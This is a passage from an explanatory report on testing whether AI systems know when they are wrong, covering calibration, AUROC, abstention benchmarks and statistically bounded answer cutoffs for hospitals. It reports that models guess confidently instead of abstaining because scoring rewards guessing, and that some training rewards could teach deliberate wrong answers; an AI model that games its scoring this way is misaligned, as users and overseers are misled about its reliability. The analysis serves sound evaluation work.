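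Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because a model can rank its answers well even when its percentages don't match how often it is right. This is a fair point, because the rule for answering needs a true probability. They also recommend calibration as a way to make a model's errors stand out, but calibration alone can't do that. They mention a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones.

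### What rescaling can repair

Suppose system C gives the same answers as B but states 99% confidence where B states 95%, and 90% where B states 45%. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 0.163. Its AUROC is still 0.83, because its scores rank the answers in the same order. If the hospital replaces 99% with 95% and 90% with 45%, C's output becomes identical to B's.

A real system produces many different scores, so the tester fits a curve that converts old scores into new ones. In Platt scaling, a common method, the tester replaces each score s with 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), choosing a and b to fit the test results. The tester should fit the curve on some cases and measure calibration on the others. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that several model families, like C, had strong discrimination but poor calibration.

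This doesn't help A, because any curve turns all of its 80% scores into the same new number. More generally, a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that better ranking typically requires changing the model or its training.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports more elaborate attempts to correct a model's confidence scores, which had an AUROC of 0.506 on specialist medical questions. Reversing the order of the scores gave 0.494. Adjusting each score by how closely the question resembled an ordinary exam question gave 0.503, and the best combination of methods gave 0.507.

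The Brier score, another common measure, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) separates this kind of score into miscalibration, which raises it, discrimination, which lowers it, and the uncertainty inherent in the data.

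| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.163 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.169 |

C has the worst Brier score of the three, but a single rescaling of its confidence scores would make it as good as B. A hospital choosing between A and C by Brier score alone would pick A, even though A's flags are useless.

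### How a test can mislead

Greater accuracy can look like better flags. Suppose an upgrade lets A get 900 cases right, and it now states 90% every time. Its selective risk at 70% coverage falls from 20% to 10%, although it still can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The area that Traub and colleagues recommend has the same weakness if read alone. For a system with accuracy a, it equals

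(1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The area is 0.100 for the original A, 0.050 for the upgraded A and 0.048 for B. The upgraded A almost matches B even though its AUROC is only 0.5, so reports should always give accuracy and AUROC alongside the area.

AUROC can change when a system gets better at the task or the questions get easier, so *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns against comparing models on it without allowing for how well each performs the task. The cleanest comparison uses two confidence scores for the same answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) did this by asking small models whether their own answers were correct and comparing the result with a score from token probabilities. For one model, on science questions, the extra check raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89 and coverage at a 10% error rate from about 1% to 46%. On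 questions about common misconceptions, AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67 and coverage at the same error rate stayed below 1%, so an AUROC above 0.5 doesn't guarantee a usable cutoff.

Averaging over easy and hard cases can also hide overconfidence on the hard ones. Suppose a system states 99% confidence on every case, and is right on 99% of 900 routine cases and 50% of 100 difficult ones. Its calibration error over all 1,000 cases is only 0.049, even though it is wrong on half of the difficult ones.

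An AUROC from a mixed set of cases can also be misleadingly high, because many of its pairs compare a right answer to an easy question with a wrong answer to a hard one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that knew how difficult each task was but nothing about the attempt in progress. It scored 0.945 over all tasks but exactly 0.5, no better than chance, when comparing attempts at the same task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), by contrast, models' stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 among questions of equal difficulty. Knowing which cases are hard is useful, but if the hospital already knows that it should check every child's dose, it doesn't need the model's confidence to identify those cases. The tester should calculate AUROC within each type of case as well as overall.

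Measures of the flags are unreliable when there are few errors. In one of She and colleagues' comparisons, a model got 96% of 200 exam questions right, so its AUROC of 0.542 rests on only 8 wrong answers. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.74, which means the flags could be misleading or fairly good. Testers need more cases for a more accurate system because it makes fewer errors. Even if 300 answered cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

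Related test cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 1,000 test cases come from 100 patients, an error in one patient's record may affect ten answers. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) handles a similar problem in exam marking. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of students, keeping each student's answers together. A hospital could do the same with patients.

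Finally, a good result on one set of cases may not carry over to another. The model that She and colleagues tried to correct had an AUROC of 0.78 on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 0.89 on a broader set of health and biology questions. Its failure on the specialist questions is an extreme case, because it got only 14.8% of them right when guessing would have scored 10%. The five newer and larger models in the same paper got between 31% and 58% of them right, but their AUROCs still ranged only from 0.41 to 0.61. She and colleagues advise testing on the hardest available questions and being sceptical of any confidence score with an AUROC below 0.55.

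Training a model to judge itself does not remove this risk. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On questions like those in training, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy. On questions from other fields, they tracked how consistent the models' answers were, which does not help detect an error that a model makes every time.

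### Serious errors and subgroups

Errors differ in how much harm they do, so someone with clinical knowledge should grade each one, preferably without seeing the confidence score. Suppose 10 of B's 200 errors could kill a patient. The 95% cutoff withholds 165 of the 200, or 82.5%, but if 6 of the potentially fatal errors are among the 35 that remain, it withholds only 4 of those 10. A report on the test should give the number of serious errors above the cutoff and describe each one. It can also include a selective risk in which the loss for each error reflects its harm. An AUROC for only 10 serious errors would be too uncertain to rely on.

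These figures can differ between groups of patients. Suppose B's 700 confident answers include 50 about children, 10 of them wrong. The error rate is then 20% for children and 3.8% for adults, although the overall rate is still 5%. The 95% interval for children is wide, from about 11% to 33%, but clearly above the adult rate. Details that should not affect the answer can also change the figures. *Calibrated?* (2026) added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither was clinically relevant. One model's AUROC fell by up to 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, while another's rose by a similar amount in one condition.

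For each group, the report should give the number of cases and errors, the calibration error, the AUROC, and the coverage and selective risk at the cutoff used for all groups. Coverage is needed because a system can keep its error rate low for a group by abstaining on most of that group's cases, and those patients then have to wait for human review.

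## How well language models recognise what they do not know

Public tests can give a hospital planning its own test some idea of what to expect. Researchers have given language models questions that have no good answer, and factual questions whose answers a model may not have learned. Models from 2024 and 2025 answered far too many of both kinds instead of abstaining. By October 2026, a few new models were much better at abstaining on factual questions, but most of the evidence on unanswerable questions comes from older or smaller models.

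### Questions with no good answer

A dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Kirichenko and colleagues use this example to introduce AbstentionBench. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept 17, then built three more from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. The collection has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, of six kinds:

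- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The background information leaves out a necessary detail.
- It is unclear what the user wants to know.

A model counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", expressed doubt, asked for the missing detail or pointed out the false premise. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched the human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

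Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A clinic that chose a model by its average score would miss this variation. Larger models were hardly any better. Average recall was about the same for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Needless abstention was a smaller problem, since models that abstained were usually right to do so.

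Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate. Some invented information missing from the question and solved the resulting problem. Giving the models more room to reason raised their accuracy further, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse.

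The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of open models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Varying the reasoning effort of o1, a closed OpenAI model, gave mixed results. Results from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, give the finding some support. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. For questions with missing background information, however, the sharpest drop came in the first stage, possibly because the example answers included few such questions.

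Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's message, that described when a model should not answer. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless abstentions. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but a hospital could try it with almost no effort. The trial should include answerable questions, because Ling and colleagues found that merely adding an option can make models abstain on questions they can answer.

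### Facts a model may not have learned

A model can also fail on a good question because it lacks the fact needed to answer it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields including health, law, business and software. The models could not search for answers and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

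A grading model sorted the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted responses, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a) and hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

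A hallucination is a plausible falsehood. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Wrong answers therefore made up 86% of the other 43% of its responses, or 37% of the total. If none of the remaining 6% were partly correct, the model declined those questions and answered 94%, and 39% of its answers (37/94) were wrong. In selective prediction, the 94% is called its coverage and the 39% its selective risk.

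The table shows the same calculation for four of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The calculation ignores partly correct answers, so the figures in the last column are slightly too high. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its other published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
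|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it often abstained, but it also knew little, so the answers it did give were the most likely to be wrong. GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate, but its answers were the most reliable. The last column is more useful to someone who sees only a model's answers, while the hallucination rate shows how the model behaves when it lacks a fact. Calculating either figure requires the model's accuracy.

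Jackson and colleagues rank models by the percentage of correct responses minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

### The results from late 2026

Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on it, at 4%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rate of 11%.

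The 4% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 86%, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' net scores, but it probably explains little of the gap in hallucination rates, since dropping a question that a model answers correctly does not change p, i or a. Models also seem unlikely to have learned the published questions, since net scores on the published and unpublished questions were almost identical across 86 models.

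Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate is also hard to interpret without its accuracy. Argon is not among the three models with the highest net scores, so at that rate it must have got less than about 49% of the questions right. About 5% of the answers it gives are wrong if its accuracy is 45%, and about 14% if its accuracy is 20%. In either case, someone else has to deal with the questions it leaves without a correct answer, which are at least half of the total.

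Two other models show the choice a buyer faces between higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Together with its 11% hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 58.6% of the questions right and 4.6% wrong, so about 7% of its answers were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong. About 24% of its answers were wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 69%, so it usually guessed when it didn't have the answer.

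The net score gives errors and correct answers equal weight, which is rarely appropriate in high-stakes work. If each error subtracted 9 points, Carbon would earn about 17 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 would lose 130. GPT-5.5 would have lost 276 on the old questions. The improvement from 2025 to late 2026 is real and matters for the argument against relying on AI, but a buyer benefits from it only by choosing the right model. The choice may also depend on the field. In the 2025 results, models from three companies led in the six fields, so a hospital should look at the scores for health and a law firm at those for law.

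### Hedges and developers' own reports

Users often have only an answer's wording to help them judge whether it is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models that had not been asked to hedge did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the questions didn't make clear what they were about. Models tried to answer 471 of these, but they stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 cases.

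Developers report on honesty in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes honesty evaluations. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested separately for false statements about the world and errors about the material the model was given. It also tested whether the model accepted false premises or gave in to pressure. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

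This is encouraging, but buyers can't use a comparison with a company's own earlier models to predict how many errors they will see. A model can be the most honest in its family and still get a quarter of its answers wrong. Independent tests such as AA-Omniscience are more useful because they ask competing models the same questions and publish the error rates.

### What models do when errors are expensive

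AA-Omniscience instructs models to abstain unless they are confident, but does not specify how confident they must be. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, which gives models an explicit error penalty, λ, of up to 100.

The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because a higher penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But the models failed to act on that confidence when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues then explicitly told them to use it in that decision, and this made almost no difference.

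The gain from applying the rule in a separate program varied considerably between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Wang and colleagues divided each score by 1 + λ to put them on a common scale, then averaged the scores for penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Its average stated confidence was only 51%, well below the 91% that a penalty of 10 requires, so the program would have blocked nearly all of its answers, and most of the gain therefore came from withholding answers. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from −0.517 to −0.169. It was badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89%, so many wrong answers still passed the cutoff.

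The rule was more useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that was easier for most of the models. Averaged over all the penalties, nine of the ten models scored above zero even without the rule, and all ten improved with it. GPT-5-nano's score rose from 0.156 to 0.264, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.366 to 0.386. An external rule helps most when a model gets a fair number of questions right and its confidence is at least a rough guide to whether it is right.

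The choice of models and the small number of questions limit how far these results apply. Wang and colleagues tested smaller or cheaper versions of closed models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) and the open models Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, the last with and without reasoning. On two of the three question sets, they used only 128 questions for each penalty. A model like Gemini 4 Argon, which abstains readily when told to answer only if confident, might also respond to a stated penalty. A buyer can check this cheaply by giving a model the same questions with penalties of 1 and 100 and comparing how often it abstains.

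### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a two-part explanation. The first part concerns the base model, which has been trained to predict text but has had no further training. The paper argues that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible errors. Anyone can turn the base model into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test for this classifier is half valid statements and half random errors. If err is how often the base model produces an error, and err_class is how often the classifier is wrong, then

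err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements it rates above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary text-prediction training tends to make δ small.

To see how the formula works, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the valid one, and err_class is one half. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

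For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the paper also links the error rate to how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. The paper points out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The second part of the explanation therefore covers why later training doesn't teach models to abstain. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave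 some, but its scoring could still favour a reasonable-looking answer that contained a hallucination.

The paper recommends adding a stated penalty for wrong answers to the popular tests that developers already use, because a new test that rewards honesty does little if developers keep competing on rankings that reward guessing.

The explanation is plausible and fits the drop in abstention after Tülu 3's final stage. The paper proves that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading and shows that such grading is common. But it doesn't train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from scoring.

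### Signals that do not reach the answer

Several researchers have found that models can carry some sign that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Without such a sign, better incentives might not help much. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models on flawed problems, such as maths questions with too little information. The models could recognise the flaw but often failed to abstain. A two-stage method that monitored the models' reasoning and intervened as they worked significantly increased abstention without reducing performance on ordinary problems.

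Kirichenko and colleagues also saw reasoning models express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer. This doubt is of limited use as a warning, because when the researchers counted it as abstention, more of the abstentions were needless, especially for a model whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at what happens inside the model before it produces its first word. They used ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. A model assigns a raw number z to every token that could come next. Some tokens usually begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and the rest begin an answer. Nguyen and colleagues defined the margin for a question x as

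Δ(x) = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token).

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. This matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81 and a range from 0.64 to 0.91. For an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin was still positive, meaning that the model leaned towards answering when it should have declined. This share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

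To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to each of the model's components. They trained the gates to increase the margin for answerable questions and reduce it for unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open or all of them closed. A component mattered if its gate resisted this push, and typically only about 5% of components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to act in the model's early layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to outweigh the earlier ones.

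A small program that read these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than choices based on the model's own margin, and it cut needless abstentions by more than half. It also worked on datasets it had not been trained on and on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. A hospital that runs an open model could in principle add a similar program, but one that buys access to a closed model normally couldn't.

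These signals concern questions that are flawed or lack the information needed for an answer. A model that has learned a false fact may show no comparable sign when asked about it. Yona and colleagues describe such errors as "honest mistakes".

### Training models to state their confidence

If scoring causes some of the guessing, changing the score during training should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this. In ordinary training of a reasoning model, the reward y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

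R = y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier score, so the model loses reward for stating high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

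Some penalties lack this second property. With the logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer the model is certain is wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so training could teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary reward training and 0.03 with their new reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

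Discrimination improved less. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities. On familiar questions, then, most of the benefit was better calibration, which a hospital could also get by rescaling a score. On six datasets unlike those in training, however, the new reward gave an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.60 for token probabilities, so the ability to rank answers carried over. Calibration carried over less well. The error was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 of ordinary training but still far too high to take the percentages at face value. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

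Another option is to train the model to decide whether to attempt a problem before it starts. Yang and colleagues gave models five tries at each problem to see which ones they could solve, then trained them to predict the result. Models trained to output the label "solve" or "delegate" kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, while those rewarded for correct predictions kept about 100% in both subjects. In one comparison, a model trained with rewards made the right choice on 87.8% of maths problems, compared with the 79.0% reported earlier for a model that learned from written explanations.

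The predictions were generally less accurate in science, which included health questions, than in maths. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, so these experiments show that the methods can work but not how much they would improve a leading commercial model. Developers of those models may already use something similar, but this matters little to buyers, who need to know how well the finished model performs on their own cases. Choosing between a model's trained abstention and a cutoff on its score is a separate decision.

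### Long tasks

Most of these tests ask for a short answer that is either right or wrong. A model that drafts a contract or summarises a patient's history makes many statements, and a single confidence score for the whole document is not much help. If a report contains 50 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. A reviewer who learns only that the report is 60% likely to be free of errors still has to check every statement, so a useful flag would have to identify the doubtful ones.

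Abstention is also harder to define during a long task. A model might complete nine steps and stop at the tenth, ask a question halfway through, or carry on with an assumption that it mentions only at the end. A decision made at the start to attempt or delegate the task can't account for a problem that turns up later. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to open-ended work, where the line between right and wrong is less clear.

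Tests of factual recall may overstate or understate how often a model will make mistakes in practice. The error rate on AA-Omniscience may be too high an estimate for a model with a search tool, which can look up facts it lacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates are especially suitable for such work, because they can pass a question to the tool when they don't have the answer. That is a reasonable guess, but their test didn't include tools. The error rate may be too low an estimate for long tasks, because an early mistake can affect every later step, while the test's questions are separate.

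Some newer tests penalise invented material in long pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test based on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and checks every document a model produces against the task's sources. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm can use this score to compare how often models produce clean work. To find out whether a model marks its doubtful passages, the firm would have to grade each statement together with any warning attached to it.

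## Setting the cutoff below which the system does not answer

The rule c ≥ λ/(1 + λ) gives the right cutoff only if the model's confidence is accurate, and it seldom is. The alternative is to fix a tolerable error rate and use test results to find a cutoff that meets it. This works with any score, even one that isn't a probability, but if the score ranks answers poorly, the system may answer very few cases.

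### The procedure

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out the procedure for language models. In outline:

1. Choose the highest tolerable error rate among answered cases, α, and an acceptable chance, δ, of ending up with a cutoff that breaks this limit. A common choice for δ is 5%.
2. List the candidate cutoffs before looking at any results.
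3. Run the finished system on a calibration set, which is a set of cases that nobody used to train or adjust it. Record each answer's score and whether the answer was right.
4. At each cutoff, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
5. Of the cutoffs whose bound is no higher than α, take the one that accepts the most cases. If there is none, the system can't meet the limit with this score and this much data.

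The fourth step uses a bound because the error rate in any one test is partly luck. The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors in n cases would occur with a probability of only δ:

Σ (n choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

System B in the earlier example made 35 errors in the 700 answers it gave with 95% confidence. The observed error rate is 5%, but with δ = 5% the bound is about 6.6%. B would therefore fail a limit of 5% or 6% and pass one of 7%. To pass, a system needs an observed error rate below the limit, by a margin that shrinks as the number of cases grows.

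### How many cases the hospital needs

If there are no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 5%, a 1% bound requires about 300 cases and a 0.1% bound about 3,000, as mentioned earlier. Any errors increase the number of cases required.

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases for a 5% bound | For a 1% bound | For a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
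| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,800 |

The table counts only accepted cases, so a system that answers half of its cases needs a calibration set twice as large as the table shows. An expert may have to mark every case, which makes a limit of 0.1% expensive to prove.

Hoeffding's bound, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), is easy to calculate by hand, but it needs more cases than the exact bound to justify the same cutoff. For 300 cases without an error, it gives 7.1% instead of 1%. Dong and Shinnou compared the two bounds on seven open models answering trivia questions, randomly splitting the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. With a 5% limit, Hoeffding's bound never produced a cutoff for six of the models, while the exact bound produced one in every split for four of the seven.

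### The correction for trying many cutoffs

A bound with δ = 5% can be too low one time in 20. A tester who calculates 26 bounds and takes the most permissive cutoff that passes has 26 chances to be misled by a bound that is too low. If the tests were independent, there would be a 74% chance that at least one bound was too low. The real chance is smaller, because neighbouring cutoffs accept mostly the same cases, but the tester doesn't know how much smaller.

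The Bonferroni correction allows for this by using δ/K at each of K cutoffs, so the chance that any of the bounds is too low is at most δ. It also requires more cases for the same bound. With 26 cutoffs, 300 cases without an error support a bound of only 2.1%, and a 1% bound requires about 620 such cases.

Fixed-sequence testing, which *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) explains, lets each test use the full δ. The tester starts with the strictest cutoff, relaxes it one step at a time and stops at the first failure, rather than trying more cutoffs until one passes by luck. The first cutoff has to accept enough cases, however. Under a 5% limit, it can't pass with fewer than 59, and testing would end there.

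Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for δ/K but use the full δ in their experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure. Their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the most permissive cutoff that passes, so neither the proof nor fixed-sequence testing quite covers their results. The error rates in their experiments still mostly stayed within the limits. One Llama model got 27.1% of a set of common-sense questions wrong. With a 10% limit, it answered 60.8% of them and got 9.0% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 39.1% and got 4.1% of those wrong. Even so, a buyer told that a product's error rate is "guaranteed" should ask how many cutoffs the vendor tried and how it corrected for them.

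### What the guarantee covers

Vendors and researchers often describe such guarantees as conformal. Conformal prediction usually gives a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, a tester might start with 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known. The tester scores how unlikely the model rated each patient's right diagnosis, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and finds the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The list for a new patient includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that. If the new patient is like the past ones, the true diagnosis's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the list includes the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

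This holds for any model, however inaccurate. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to have come in any order.

The 90% is an average over all the lists, but a hospital may want to act only on those with a single diagnosis. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get such a list. The true diagnosis is missing from about 100 of the 1,000 lists, and all 100 could be among the 600, which would make 17% of the single diagnoses wrong. The hospital therefore needs a bound on selective risk instead. *Learn then Test* (2021) obtains one with an exact binomial test at each cutoff, the same calculation as in the procedure above.

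That bound is also an average over the accepted cases. Under a 5% limit, most of the errors may fall on a few difficult cases, so some patients' answers can have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

δ limits how often the whole procedure ends with a bad cutoff, and an attempt that finds no cutoff counts as a success. When cutoffs are hard to find, the few that turn up may have passed by luck. In Dong and Shinnou's test of one weak model with a 5% limit, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a cutoff, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. A hospital can check for this problem by redrawing its calibration set at random many times. If most draws produce no cutoff, it should distrust the cutoffs that the other draws produce.

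### Intensive-care predictions

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, applied the procedure to intensive-care patients' records. Their main model used 36 facts from a patient's first 24 hours, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to predict whether the patient would stay longer than 72 hours. They trained it on 4,000 patients and tested it on another 1,000, and its predictions were wrong for 222 of those.

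The researchers then randomly split those 1,000 patients into 500 to choose the cutoff and 500 to check it, and repeated the split 1,000 times. They tried 26 cutoffs from 50% to 100% confidence, with δ = 5% and the Bonferroni correction.

| Limit on the error rate | Splits with no usable cutoff | Average share of predictions passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 94.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 49.9% | 15.0% |

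The 15% average includes the splits that produced no cutoff. In the other splits, about 30% of predictions passed on average, and in some more than 60% did. Two hospitals with the same model and 500 patients each could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much work the model can do.

Part of the problem is the model and part is the amount of data. Yu and colleagues also tested a looser rule, which accepted 76.5% of the predictions, and 18.4% of those were wrong. This is so close to 20% that proving it is lower, with the correction, would take more than 5,000 accepted cases, and each calibration half contained about 380. The procedure is also cautious, since the error rate exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of splits, although δ allowed 5%.

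Models that predicted death in hospital did far better, with 86–97% of their predictions passing the cutoff under a 10% limit on errors. But a low error rate was easy to achieve because few patients died. About 11% died in the main dataset and about 9% in a second dataset from some 200 hospitals, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would have had an error rate of 9–11%. A hospital would also need a separate limit on missed deaths, because an overall error rate doesn't show how many a model missed.

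The looser rule used a "trust score" that combined the model's confidence with computed ratings of its explanations and of how well they agreed with guidelines. The ratings did not help find errors, and the rule made the same decision as a cutoff on confidence alone in 99.4% of cases. It let through 141 of the 222 errors, including one for a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function. The model predicted a short stay with 78% confidence, but the patient stayed longer than 72 hours.

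A stricter cutoff would have stopped that prediction, along with many correct ones. But no cutoff can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score, as with system B's 95% answers. The model assigned 57.3% confidence to both a correct prediction for a 94-year-old and a wrong one for a 59-year-old with severely abnormal kidney results.

### Endoscopy images and distribution shift

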